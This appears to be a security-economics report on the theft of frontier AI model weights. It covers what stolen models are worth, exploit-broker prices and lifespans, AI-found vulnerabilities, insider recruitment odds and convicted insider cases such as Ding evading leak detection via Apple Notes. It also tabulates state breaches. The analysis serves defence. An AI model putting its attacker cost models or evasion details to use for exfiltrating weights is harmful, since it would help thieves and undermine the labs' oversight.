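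The two arguments also depend on each other. According to the three agencies, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Fable 5. If American labs made distillation much harder, the best Chinese open-weight models would probably fall further behind, and thieves would lose both substitutes. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports a similar view from Kratsios, that distilled models' abilities may not hold up as labs get better at detecting the practice. Good open models make weight theft less attractive today, but a lab can't count on this if its own defences against distillation would end it.

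### A worked example

Suppose a public model would cost $500 million to replace. After electricity and engineers are paid for, each chip running it produces $1,000 a month more for the thief than it would running the best open-weight model. The thief has either 1,000 or 50,000 chips, and the model stays ahead of open-weight models for either 6 or 18 months. Ignoring the time needed for training, the weights are worth at most $500 million, because the thief could train an equal model for that amount.

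| Thief's chips | Useful life of 6 months | Useful life of 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $6 million | $18 million |
| 50,000 | $300 million | $500 million (the limit; $900 million without it) |

The value of a stolen model depends most on how many chips the thief has. A thief with 50,000 chips gets 50 times as much value as a thief with 1,000 if the model stays useful for six months, and about 28 times as much if it stays useful for eighteen. Tripling the useful life at most triples the value. The replacement cost doesn't affect the model's value to the thief with 1,000 chips, who could not have trained it anyway. At one-in-ten odds of success, a $10 million operation is therefore worthwhile only for the thief with 50,000 chips, whether the model stays useful for six months or eighteen.

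The $1,000 advantage per chip is the least certain assumption. It would fall to zero if somebody published an equally good model. It could also be far higher for an intelligence service that uses its chips only for its most important targets. At $100,000 per chip per month, even 1,000 chips would produce $600 million in six months, enough to reach the $500 million limit. A thief's shortage of chips therefore protects a lab if the thief wants to sell ordinary work, but not if the thief has a few extremely valuable jobs for the model.

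### Models that only the lab can use

These calculations assume that the thief can buy, distil or download something similar. Anthropic's internal Model 2 has no substitute. Anthropic's researchers use it heavily to write software and automate engineering, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). Outsiders can't send it requests, so they can't distil it through fake accounts. Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview are closed to the general public, and Anthropic has not seen distillation attempts against them.

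Model 2's value depends heavily on what the thief wants it for. A thief who wanted a general assistant would gain little over the public models, because Model 2 is only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on a general index of ability, a lead that thezvi equates to about a month of progress. A rival AI developer could gain much more, because Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, against 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5.

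Aschenbrenner's main fear in 2024 was the theft of a model that could automate AI research. He thought that stealing GPT-4 without the methods behind it would not help China much, but that an automated researcher would let a country that was far behind start improving its own models immediately. Banerjee imagines a stolen model that makes AI research five times faster. In six months, the thief would complete research that would otherwise have taken 30 months, a gain of two years.

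That estimate is probably too high, because AI research also needs chips for experiments. If half of the work consists of waiting for experiments that the model cannot speed up, and the model makes the other half five times faster, the thief would do 10 months of research in six. That is a gain of four months instead of 24. But four months could be enough to close the gap Anthropic describes between China's best models and America's, and the thief could keep using the model after that.

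## What do exploit markets show about the cost of breaking in?

The attacker also weighs *C*, the cost of the operation. States keep most of that cost secret, but some firms that buy exploits advertise what they will pay. Their prices suggest that the exploits for a serious break-in cost a few million dollars, which is more than most criminals can spend but a small expense for the most capable states.

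### How the market works

Independent researchers and specialist companies look for flaws in widely used software and write exploits for them. Some sell directly to governments. Others sell to exploit brokers, firms that resell the exploits, mostly to governments. The most expensive products are full chains, sets of exploits that together take control of a device. Of these, zero-click chains, which need no action from the victim, cost the most. A single flaw is worth far less because it may be unreliable or another layer of defence may make it useless.

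Exploit buyers pay for secrecy as well as code. If the software's maker learns of the flaw and fixes it, the exploit stops working on every updated device. Each extra customer who uses the exploit makes discovery more likely, so buyers pay more for an exclusive sale. In *Introducing the Half-Day*, d'Antoine (2026), who runs Margin Research, a company in this business, explains that buyers can't inspect an exploit before paying and that it may lose its value if they wait.

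Buyers reduce their risk by paying part of the price after confirming that the exploit works and the rest over the following months if it keeps working. This gives the seller a reason to update the exploit when the target software changes and to avoid selling it to someone who might use it carelessly. According to *What Is a Bug Worth?*, an analysis of exploit prices, a government contract pays for maintained access rather than for an exploit chain. Former brokers cited there put the middleman's commission at about 15 to 17 per cent.

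Software makers compete for the same flaws through bug bounties, which pay people to report a flaw so that the maker can fix it. Apple offers up to $2 million for the most sophisticated chains, or more than $5 million with bonuses, according to MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026). Most rewards are much smaller. When Apple announced the $2 million award, it had paid about $35 million to some 800 researchers since 2020, or roughly $44,000 each. According to TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege*, Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, offers 20 to 40 times as much for a full phone chain as TrendAI's own hacking contests do. Bounties still attract sellers because they are legal, bring public credit and don't require the finder to keep an exploit working for months.

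### Advertised prices and sale prices

| Buyer | Date of offer | Highest advertised price | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zerodium | 2015 | $500,000 ($1 million in a special offer) | iPhone |
| Zerodium | Last known list | $2.5 million | Android phone |
| Operation Zero (Russia) | September 2023 | $20 million | iPhone or Android phone |
| Crowdfense | 2024 | $7 million | iPhone |
| Operation Zero | 2025 | $4 million | Telegram, a messaging app |
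| Advanced Security Solutions (UAE) | August 2025 | $20 million | Any smartphone, by text message |

The 2015 prices come from SecurityWeek. Zerodium's later list and Crowdfense's list, which was still the published one in early 2026, come from TrendAI. *Russian zero-day broker is willing to pay $20M for zero-day exploits* (Paganini, 2023) reports Operation Zero's record offer. The firm had cut its top price for phone exploits to $2.5 million by the time it made its Telegram offer, according to Mexico Business News' *Operation Zero Offers up to US$4 Million for Telegram Exploits*. Red Hot Cyber's *$20 million in zero-day exploits from broker Advanced Security Solutions* (2025) describes the last buyer in the table, which had opened the month the article was published.

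Phone exploits are at the expensive end of the market, and a thief who wants model weights may not need one. Crowdfense lists only $100,000 for an exploit against a Cisco or Fortinet firewall, which sits between a company's network and the internet. TrendAI thinks such exploits are badly underpriced, because a single one can give an attacker access to hundreds of organisations.

Prices for phone exploit chains have risen a lot since 2015, probably because phones have become harder to hack. But the prices in the table are offers, and most are maximums. Operation Zero's range in 2023 started at $200,000, 1% of its maximum. Advertising a large offer also costs a buyer nothing and brings publicity. Krebs on Security (2026) reported in July that IRIS C2, a company advertising million-dollar payouts, was run by two convicted felons who had previously operated fake intelligence companies.

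Even the two $20 million offers may not be independent evidence of demand. The US Treasury sanctioned both firms in February 2026. It links the Emirati firm to Azizjon Mamashoyev, who it says materially helped the owner of Operation Zero, the other firm.

*Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) sorts price evidence into eight grades and ranks brokers' price lists sixth, below press reports with anonymous sources. It counts only the top four grades as confirmed sales. In one confirmed sale, the Australian firm Azimuth received $900,000 for getting into the iPhone of the attacker in San Bernardino, California.

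Price lists can also understate what a government pays, because they give the price paid to the finder. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) mentions a research firm that charged three to five times Zerodium's published prices.

### What Operation Zero actually paid

Court records from one theft show the terms of real contracts. Peter Williams was an executive at Trenchant, a division of the defence contractor L3Harris that makes hacking tools for the US government and its allies. Azimuth had become part of Trenchant. Between 2022 and 2025, he stole at least eight exploit components and sold them to Operation Zero under the name John Taylor.

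Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* gives the prices of three of Williams's contracts with Operation Zero. The first, in 2022, was for about $240,000, and Operation Zero promised more once it confirmed that the exploit worked. A contract from December 2023 was for $2 million. The last, in June 2025, was for $500,000, with $300,000 upfront and two later payments of $100,000 each. For one exploit, Williams also agreed to provide at least three months of support at $10,000 a month.

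The contracts promised a total of about $4 million, an average of $500,000 per component, while Operation Zero was advertising up to $20 million for a full chain. These prices are not fully comparable, because a component is only part of a chain. But Williams is known to have received only about $1.3 million, about a third of what the contracts promised. A seller of stolen goods also has little bargaining power, so an honest seller might have got more.

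The theft cost Trenchant much more than Williams earned. Williams told the FBI that just two of the tools were worth about $35 million to the company. Prosecutors asked for that much in restitution, and the court ordered $11.3 million, as Zero Day later reported. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia, announced his 87-month prison term in February 2026 in *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

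Operation Zero passed some of the tools on to at least one other user, and Williams discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had sold. Exclusivity is hard to enforce in this market because nobody can sue. The case also shows how a state can get exploits for much less than they cost to develop. Trenchant kept its code on a network with no internet connection, and Williams carried it out on a portable drive. When the company learned of the leak, it put Williams in charge of the internal investigation.

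### How long an exploit lasts

An exploit works only until somebody fixes the flaw it uses, so its real cost depends on how long it lasts as well as on its price. Ablon and Bogart's RAND study was the first public attempt to measure that lifespan using flaws that were still secret. Their data covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016 and came from a private research group they call BUSBY, which they treat as a stand-in for a state. The exploits targeted products from 64 software makers, most often Microsoft and Linux.

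They then checked which flaws had become public. Many had not, so averaging the lifetimes of only those that had would have given too low a figure. They used a method from medical research that also counts patients who are still alive at the end of a study. The estimated average life expectancy was 6.9 years. A quarter of the flaws became public within about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Over 70 per cent of the exploits had each taken BUSBY's developers a month or less to write.

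Outsiders independently found and published 0.87 per cent of the flaws in the stockpile over 90 days, 5.7 per cent in a typical year, and 40 per cent over the whole fourteen years.

Ablon warned that the results apply only to similar collections. Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, disputed them at the time in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, saying that the average life was closer to one year, with a maximum of three. The difference matters a great deal for a long operation, such as a theft that needs four separate flaws to stay secret for a year. If each flaw has a 5.7 per cent chance of discovery in that year, all four stay secret about 79 per cent of the time. If flaws last a year on average and the risk of discovery is constant, all four stay secret only about 2 per cent of the time.

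The study's figures are now best treated as historical, because they cover a period when skilled people had to find nearly every flaw and end ten years before AI models began finding thousands of flaws.

The figures also became part of a debate over whether a government that finds or buys a flaw should keep it for spying or tell the software's maker, which protects everyone who uses the software, including the government's own citizens. The case for disclosure is stronger the more often rivals find the same flaws, because secrecy then leaves the government's own side exposed. If rivals rarely find them, disclosure gives up a weapon for little protection. BUSBY's low rate of rediscovery supported keeping flaws secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the study measured how often flaws became public, while critics of secrecy worry about rival spy agencies that find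 the same flaw and say nothing.

The US government disclosed 39 zero-days in 2023, according to Zero Day, but that figure doesn't show how many it kept. Stockpiled tools can also leak. Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) describes Coruna, an iPhone hacking kit that cost millions of dollars to develop and ended up with both foreign adversaries and criminals. Two former L3Harris employees said Trenchant had built at least part of it. The criminals got a tool they could never have afforded to commission, so high development costs protect potential victims only while the owner keeps the tool secret.

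### Prices against budgets

An attacker who bought four exploits at Crowdfense's listed prices would pay $2.2 million: $100,000 for a corporate firewall, $1.5 million for the Chrome browser on a desktop computer, $100,000 for gaining full control of a Linux machine, and $500,000 for breaking out of a virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares hardware with others). At the fivefold markup that Ablon and Bogart mention, the total would be $11 million.

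| Attacker class | Budget for one operation | Share spent at $2.2 million | Share spent at $11 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC3 (crime syndicates) | $1 million | 220% | 1,100% |
| OC4 (standard state operation) | $10 million | 22% | 110% |
| OC5 (top-priority state operation) | $1 billion | 0.2% | 1.1% |

A crime syndicate can't afford the set at either price, but it could buy the firewall exploit alone or use a cheaper way in. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) observe in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* that attackers take the cheapest reliable route, which is often a stolen password or a known flaw that the victim hasn't fixed. Purchase prices therefore deter most criminals only when the target is well defended.

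The cost would be small for a top-priority state operation. Even with a $7 million iPhone chain added and everything bought at five times the listed price, the total would be $46 million, less than 5 per cent of the OC5 ceiling. A standard state operation could afford the four exploits at the listed price but not at the highest markup. It may not need to buy them, because a state can use exploits it already has.

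Other constraints, such as staffing, are more likely than exploit prices to hold a state back. If the OC4 budget also has to cover the operation's 100 staff, paying them $100,000 each for a year would leave nothing for exploits. Skilled staff are also hard to hire quickly, and while they work on one target they can't work on another.

Exploits also need upkeep, because an update to the target software can break them even if nobody has discovered the flaw. In a separate study of a cyber weapons programme, RAND estimated that keeping at least five weapons working for five years would cost between $125 million and $375 million, or $5 million to $15 million per weapon per year. A state that used the five weapons in 100 operations a year would pay $250,000 to $750,000 per operation. Sharing weapons across operations lowers the cost of each one, but a careless operation can then spoil many others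 that use the same weapons.

The risk of losing an exploit can cost an attacker more than the exploit itself. Suppose a hypothetical $7 million exploit also supports other spying worth $20 million. If a lab has a 20 per cent chance of noticing the attack and exposing the flaw, the expected cost of using the exploit there is $5.4 million. If better monitoring raises the chance to 80 per cent, the expected cost rises to $21.6 million. A lab can therefore make itself a more expensive target by improving detection, even if it can't prevent the break-in. This works less well against $100,000 firewall exploits, which TrendAI describes as cheap enough for states to treat as expendable. Exposure can also bring sanctions or retaliation, which a state may care about more than money.

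### When AI finds the flaws

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find flaws in their own software before attackers did. By late May, the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). In June, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join.

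Pesoli and colleagues worked out what some of this cost. In one campaign, Anthropic ran the model a thousand times for under $20,000 and reported several dozen findings. If "several dozen" means 24 to 48, the average cost per finding was at most $417 to $833. The run that found the best-known flaw, in the OpenBSD operating system, cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

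Turning a vulnerability into an exploit that a broker would buy takes much more work. Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to write Firefox exploits with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. It got two crude exploits, which worked only in a test environment with some of the browser's defences switched off. People also have to check the findings. Of 112 reports Anthropic submitted to Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, 22 were real vulnerabilities. Pesoli and colleagues estimate that checking a similar batch could cost $255 to $2,545 per real vulnerability, at least as much as finding it.

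Defenders have used these tools on a large scale. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, and credited Mythos with finding 271 of the bugs it fixed that month for Firefox 150. Apple fixed almost 90 vulnerabilities in iOS 26.6, and MacRumors says Claude and OpenAI's Codex Security helped find some of them. Each fix may also make useless an exploit that a state was keeping for later. d'Antoine coined the term "half-day" for a zero-day exploit in software that AI models search so heavily that others will probably find the same flaw soon. A half-day is as useful as any other zero-day, but only for a short time.

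A stockpile of exploits costs more to maintain when each exploit has a shorter life. A $2 million exploit costs about $290,000 a year if it lasts 6.9 years, but the full $2 million if it lasts only one. If AI shortens exploits' lives, attackers will pay more per year unless it also cuts the cost of a working exploit by at least the same proportion.

Attackers can also use AI to find flaws, and they don't have to fix them. Anthropic says progress is now limited by how fast people can verify, disclose and patch flaws. Apple capped the number of reports each person could have open from June 2026, after AI-generated submissions overwhelmed its reviewers, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings*. Many widely used open-source projects depend on volunteers who check reports in their spare time.

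A patch protects only those who install it. Ivanti, which makes devices for remote access to company networks, patched a severe flaw in February 2025. About a month later, according to TrendAI, a state-backed group began attacking customers who had not updated. Attackers can also study a patch to learn what it fixes, and AI could make that much faster.

In Anderson's example, there are a million bugs, of which the attacker finds one and the defender finds 1 per cent. The example helps to show when each side gains. Suppose AI speeds up both sides' testing by the same factor.

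| Speed-up for both sides | Bugs the attacker finds | Still usable if the defender fixes all it finds | Still usable if it fixes one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | About 1 | About 1 |
| 100 times | 100 | 37 | 94 |
| 1,000 times | 1,000 | Fewer than 1 | 900 |

A moderate speed-up in finding bugs helps the attacker, because the defender still misses many of them, but a very large one lets the defender eventually find nearly all of them, which helps only if fixes keep pace with discoveries. The example leaves out the new bugs that programmers and AI keep adding. It also assumes both sides get the same tools at once, while Glasswing gave defenders a head start over attackers who rely on open-weight models. The value of that head start depends on how many of the 10,000 flaws Glasswing's partners had fixed before those attackers got comparable models.

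Exploit prices don't yet show whether AI has made flaws cheaper to find. Vlcek, in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, argues that it hasn't for the targets that matter most, because brokers still offer up to $9 million for a zero-click phone chain. But Vlcek's company sells AI tools for finding flaws, and the $9 million is another advertised maximum. Crowdfense's price list dates from 2024, before Mythos existed. High prices could also mean that defenders are fixing more flaws and making exploits scarcer, which would be good for labs.

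AI also makes the case for governments to disclose flaws, rather than keep them secret, stronger than it was in 2017, at least for popular software that AI models search heavily. If a rival's model is likely to find the same flaw within months, a government that keeps it secret has less time to use it for spying and leaves its own side at greater risk. Old or obscure systems may still hold flaws that last for years.

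A frontier lab is better placed than most defenders because it can search its own code with unreleased models and install patches within hours. It still has to wait for suppliers to fix their firewalls, browsers and cloud software. Stealing a large file also takes time, so a state that depends on half-days may lose access before it finishes copying, unless it has already planted another way in. An employee with legitimate access doesn't need an exploit to steal the weights.

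## How hard is it to recruit or place an insider?

An engineer who works on a lab's models already has the access an outside attacker is trying to get, including a valid login and an approved computer, and has some idea of what the security team watches. A state that recruits such an engineer may not need the $2.2 million set of exploits, and the rewards offered to insiders in known cases are often small by comparison. A Chinese start-up offered the Google engineer Linwei Ding a job at about $14,800 a month, or less than $180,000 a year, according to NTD's *Former Google Engineer Faces New Charges Over Alleged Theft of AI Secrets*.

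Besides offering a reward, a recruiter must risk being reported by the person they approach. Suppose one in ten people says yes, half of those who refuse report the approach, and a single report ends the operation. The recruiter then has about an 18 per cent chance of getting a yes before a report. If only a tenth of those who refuse report it, the chance rises to about 53 per cent. A lab can therefore make recruitment much harder by making it easy and safe for staff to report approaches.

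### Why people do it, and how a state can place its own

A bribe has to exceed what the insider expects to lose by taking it. Suppose an engineer expects to earn $5 million over the next few years, a data-centre technician expects to earn $400,000, and each sees a 20 per cent chance of getting caught and losing all of it. Ignoring the risk of prison and any moral objections, the bribe has to exceed $1 million for the engineer but only $80,000 for the technician. Frontier labs pay their researchers very well, so a recruiter offering money will probably have more success with contractors and support staff.

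States have recruited insiders at technology companies before. In August 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of acting as a Saudi agent. According to the US Justice Department's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*, he gave Saudi officials private information about users who interested them, including dissidents, and then gave the FBI false documents about payments he had received from one of those officials.

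Coercion works on people who aren't tempted by money. A state can threaten to expose a person's secret or to harm relatives who live under its control. Some of the people most vulnerable to these threats may have emigrated because they disliked that government. A recruiter can also pay someone for a small favour and then use it to blackmail them.

An insider may act from conviction and want no reward, believing, for example, that a powerful model should belong to everyone or that no single country should have it. A grievance, such as a lost promotion or a layoff, can make any recruitment approach more likely to succeed. Convictions and grievances can both develop years after someone joins, too late for a background check at hiring to detect them.

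A state can also get its own agent hired. RAND's experts thought this was much more feasible for states than for criminals. The agent has to pass difficult technical interviews and then wait for access to the weights. A job with one of the lab's suppliers may be easier to get, and some suppliers' staff work very close to the weights.

### Confirmed cases

Ding wrote software for the data centres where Google trains its AI models. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account, according to a later US Justice Department indictment. The files described Google's chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. They would have helped a rival train models, but they did not include model weights.

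The US Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* alleges that Ding evaded Google's leak detection software simply by pasting material into Apple's Notes app, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading those. In December 2023, about a year and a half after the first upload, a colleague allegedly scanned Ding's badge at a Google building to hide that Ding was in China, where he had by then founded an AI company.

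In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit China's government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Ding's lawyers had argued that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the files. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports, yet Ding was able to keep copying Google's files for nearly a year.

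Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison and ordered to pay more than $189,000 in restitution, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). The restitution equals about 13 months of the salary he was offered. Ding is appealing. Other thieves have received much longer sentences. Chenguang Gong, an engineer who took more than 3,600 files from a company that developed missile-detection technology, got 46 months after pleading guilty to one count, the US Justice Department announced. Peter Williams, who sold exploits to a Russian broker, got 87 months. An insider who steals for a private start-up may face a fairly light sentence even if a foreign state would eventually benefit.

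In May 2025 Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, disclosed that criminals had paid support workers outside the United States to copy customers' records. A later lawsuit alleged that one worker got $200 for each photograph of an account. The theft began in December 2024 and affected 69,461 customers. Coinbase had caught and dismissed some of the workers, but it did not connect the incidents until the criminals demanded $20 million in May 2025. It refused to pay and estimated its total costs at $180 million to $400 million.

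North Korea has placed its own people in Western companies on a large scale as remote IT workers, who apply under stolen or borrowed identities, mainly to earn money for the state. Christina Chapman, an American, kept the workers' company laptops at her home in Arizona so that the workers seemed to log in from the United States. From 2020 to 2023, the scheme placed workers at more than 300 American companies and brought in over $17 million. In July 2025, a court sentenced Chapman to eight and a half years in prison.

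North Korea profited from these placements because the victims paid the workers' wages. The scheme depended on remote work, though, and most of the jobs were ordinary IT roles. A lab that interviews people in person and allows access to weights only from its offices would be much harder to infiltrate this way. The workers also tried to get jobs at US government agencies, which check identities more carefully, and mostly failed.

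### Accusations that no court has decided

xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, in August 2025, alleging that he had stolen secrets about its Grok model to take to OpenAI and had quit three days after selling about $7 million in company shares. According to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), xAI also claims that Li admitted the theft in writing with a criminal lawyer present. The FBI is investigating. In Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v OpenAI Lawsuit*, the lawyer Sarah Tishler says that Li's silence could count against him in the civil case, but that his answers could be used in the criminal one.

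xAI also sued OpenAI and lost. OpenAI said that Li never worked there and that it neither wanted nor had xAI's secrets, Konduparty (2026) reports. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit for good, because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything or knew that he had. Lin reasoned that employers would otherwise risk liability whenever they asked candidates about past work, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*. Rivals can therefore learn a good deal about a lab's methods just by interviewing and hiring its staff.

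Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer from Saudi Arabia, was arrested on 9 October 2026. Kanchwala (2026) summarises the criminal complaint in *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device*. OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The company believes the recorder had been there for about two days. Alfozan allegedly was not authorised to enter the room, and security staff allegedly found a similar recorder in his bag.

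Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. Constantin (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*, reports that the trial will start on 20 January 2027, that prosecutors have not charged Alfozan with espionage, and that OpenAI found no proof that he took source code or customer data. Any reward for the alleged interception is unknown.

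Prosecutors have pointed to links with the Saudi state, saying that the Saudi government originally paid for one-way flights for Alfozan's wife and baby and that a member of the Saudi military later rebooked them, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese news report. The defence replied that the member of the military was the wife's brother-in-law and that she left because of a visa problem. In November a judge granted Alfozan $1 million bail, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

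### How many people should have access?

Suppose that 200 people can each copy the weights without help, and that a recruiter has a 0.5 per cent chance of winning over each of them in a given year. If these chances are independent, the probability of recruiting at least one person that year is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63 per cent.

With two-party control, the recruiter needs two people instead of one, unless the approver is careless. The last column of the table assumes a lone recruit has a one-in-five chance of getting a colleague to approve the copying without checking it properly.

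| People with access | At least one recruit | At least two recruits | Theft succeeds if approvers are sometimes careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 63% | 26% | 34% |
| 20 | 10% | 0.4% | 2% |

Two-party control and a smaller group each make the other more effective. Two-party control cuts the risk by a bit more than half in the large group but by about 95 per cent in the small one, because two recruits among 20 people are unlikely. Careless approval raises the small group's risk to 2 per cent, about five times what it would be with careful approvers.

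The assumption of independence is optimistic, especially for a small group. One recruit can introduce the recruiter to friends, and a bitter dispute or a round of layoffs can affect the whole team at once. Suppose that one year in ten is bad, and that each person's chance of recruitment is 5 per cent in a bad year and zero in other years. The average is still 0.5 per cent a year. The chance of at least one recruit among 20 people falls from 10 to 6 per cent a year, but the chance of at least two rises to 2.6 per cent, about six times as high as under independence.

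The 0.5 per cent figure is illustrative. Nobody has measured the real one, and public cases include only the insiders who got caught. It also depends on how hard the attacker tries. A state targeting 20 people instead of 200 can study each of them more closely. If that raised each person's chance of being recruited to 5 per cent, the probability would be 64 per cent for at least one recruit and 26 per cent for at least two, almost the same as for the 200 people, so a short access list helps most when the lab also protects the people on it.

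Two-party control also has to cover every way of copying the weights. If one administrator alone can change the approval system or restore a backup, an attacker needs to recruit only that administrator.

### What vetting and monitoring cost

Vetting slows hiring. A US Top Secret clearance usually takes months and, with rare exceptions, is open only to citizens. Many of the best AI researchers in the United States were born abroad, and few would wait months when a rival could hire them within weeks. A lab that required clearances for all its researchers would lose people it needs. It could require clearances only for staff who can copy the weights, but that might still exclude some of its best engineers.

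Vetting also produces many false alarms for each foreign agent it catches, because agents are rare. Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees, two of whom are agents, and its checks catch 80 per cent of agents but wrongly flag 5 per cent of everyone else. It would flag about 50 innocent people and one or two agents. If it dismissed everyone it flagged, about 97 per cent of those dismissed would be innocent.

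Using nationality as a shortcut for vetting employees would be unfair to many loyal people and would miss many of the actual threats. Chapman was American, and Williams, who sold to a Russian broker, was Australian. American law also forbids most discrimination by national origin. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage that critics accused of treating scientists of Chinese origin as suspects. Several of its cases against academics collapsed. In one, a judge acquitted the engineer Anming Hu, who had lost his university job and spent more than a year under house arrest.

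Discrimination against foreign-born researchers can make a lab less secure as well as less fair. They may be the first people a foreign state approaches, which makes them some of the lab's best sources of warning. If they expect suspicion or dismissal for reporting an approach, they may keep quiet. In the earlier example, the recruiter's chance of success nearly tripled when the share of refusers who reported the approach fell from one half to one tenth.

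Monitoring employees' messages might reveal a recruiter, but it might also deter staff from raising concerns about a dangerous model. Logging every attempt to copy weights is much less intrusive and covers the most important step in a theft. Narrow monitoring can be evaded, as Ding's use of Apple Notes shows, but a terabyte of weights is much harder to disguise than a few pages of text.

Dividing a lab into compartments slows research because people cannot see work that might help them or spot mistakes in other teams' work. It would most affect researchers who study a model's internal workings, since they need the weights themselves and not just the model's answers. A lab can reduce the slowdown by letting them run experiments on the weights inside a protected system that prevents them from copying the file. The other 180 people in the example could then keep doing much of their work.

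### Do cloud staff count as insiders?

Anthropic excludes "sophisticated insiders" from its security standard. A critic on an online forum pointed out that this group could include staff at the cloud companies that run Anthropic's models, because they may also have access to systems that process weights. The critic estimated that the term would then cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas people who had read the policy expected 50 to 100.

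Either reading is a problem for Anthropic. If cloud staff count as sophisticated insiders, Anthropic hasn't committed to stopping them under the standard, which is a much larger gap than most readers would expect. If they don't count, Anthropic has promised to stop them, and the critic doubted that it could.

An Anthropic employee replied that the definition was meant to cover people with authorised access to the weights, most of whom worked at Anthropic, but could not explain why the policy was worded differently. On this reading, the standard should stop a technician who can touch the machines but has no permission to use the weights. The employee believed that Anthropic was well protected against such people, but did not know all the details of how the company had vetted its cloud partners' controls.

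The argument then turned to whether cloud staff could get the weights. Another commenter described Amazon's Nitro system, which is designed so that no Amazon employee, however senior, can read customers' data. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine this claim. The critic replied that people with unlimited physical access to hardware have a long history of defeating such protections, and that a moderately skilled team could extract the weights from a typical server. The critic also cited an Anthropic paper on what data centres would need to resist physical attacks, as a sign that they did not yet meet that standard.

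These claims are mostly about different attackers. The NCC review is good evidence that a lone employee would fail to read the weights through Amazon's own tools. It is much weaker evidence that a team able to take a server apart would fail, especially if a manager helped to keep supervisors away. A state would probably need several recruits to form such a team, but it could look for them at any of the data centres that run the model.

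The critic later suggested that the number of outsiders with the opportunity and a motive might be in the hundreds, or only in the tens. If each person had a 0.5 per cent chance of being recruited in a given year, the chance of at least one recruit that year would be 22 per cent among 50 people and almost 100 per cent among 2,000. But most of those 2,000 could not copy the weights alone, so the headcount exaggerates the danger. Anthropic could settle much of the dispute by publishing how many people at its cloud providers could copy the weights alone, and how many could do it with one accomplice.

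## What happened when states attacked other high-value targets?

Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of weights from a frontier lab, so the best evidence of how states steal closely guarded files comes from other victims. Some, such as Microsoft and the CIA, had far more experience resisting foreign spies than any AI lab, and still lost information they badly wanted to protect.

### Eight breaches

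| Target | What the thief got | Attacker | Way in | Time undetected | Who discovered it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2009 (Operation Aurora) | Intellectual property, access to some Gmail accounts | Group linked to China | Flaw in a web browser | Probably weeks or months | Google | New login system and internal network security |
| RSA, 2011 | Secret keys behind SecurID login codes | Group linked to China | Malicious email attachment | Probably days or weeks | RSA | Replacement login devices for customers |
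| NSA, 2016–17 (**leak, origin unresolved**) | Hacking tools | Unknown; the "Shadow Brokers" published them | Unknown | Unknown, perhaps up to three years | The public learned from the leakers | Microsoft fixed the worst flaws a month before those tools came out |
| CIA, 2016–17 (**leak by an employee**) | Hacking tools ("Vault 7") | A CIA employee | Legitimate access | About a year | WikiLeaks announced it | A task force called for monitoring and tighter access |
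| SolarWinds, 2020 (**first entry unresolved**) | A route into customers' networks | Russia's foreign intelligence service | Hidden code in software updates | Almost two years | FireEye, a customer | New process for building software, new US rules for suppliers |
| Microsoft, 2023 (**origin of key theft unresolved**) | A signing key, then government emails | Group linked to China | Unknown for the key | Unknown for the key, about a month for the emails | US State Department, a customer | Keys moved to dedicated hardware |
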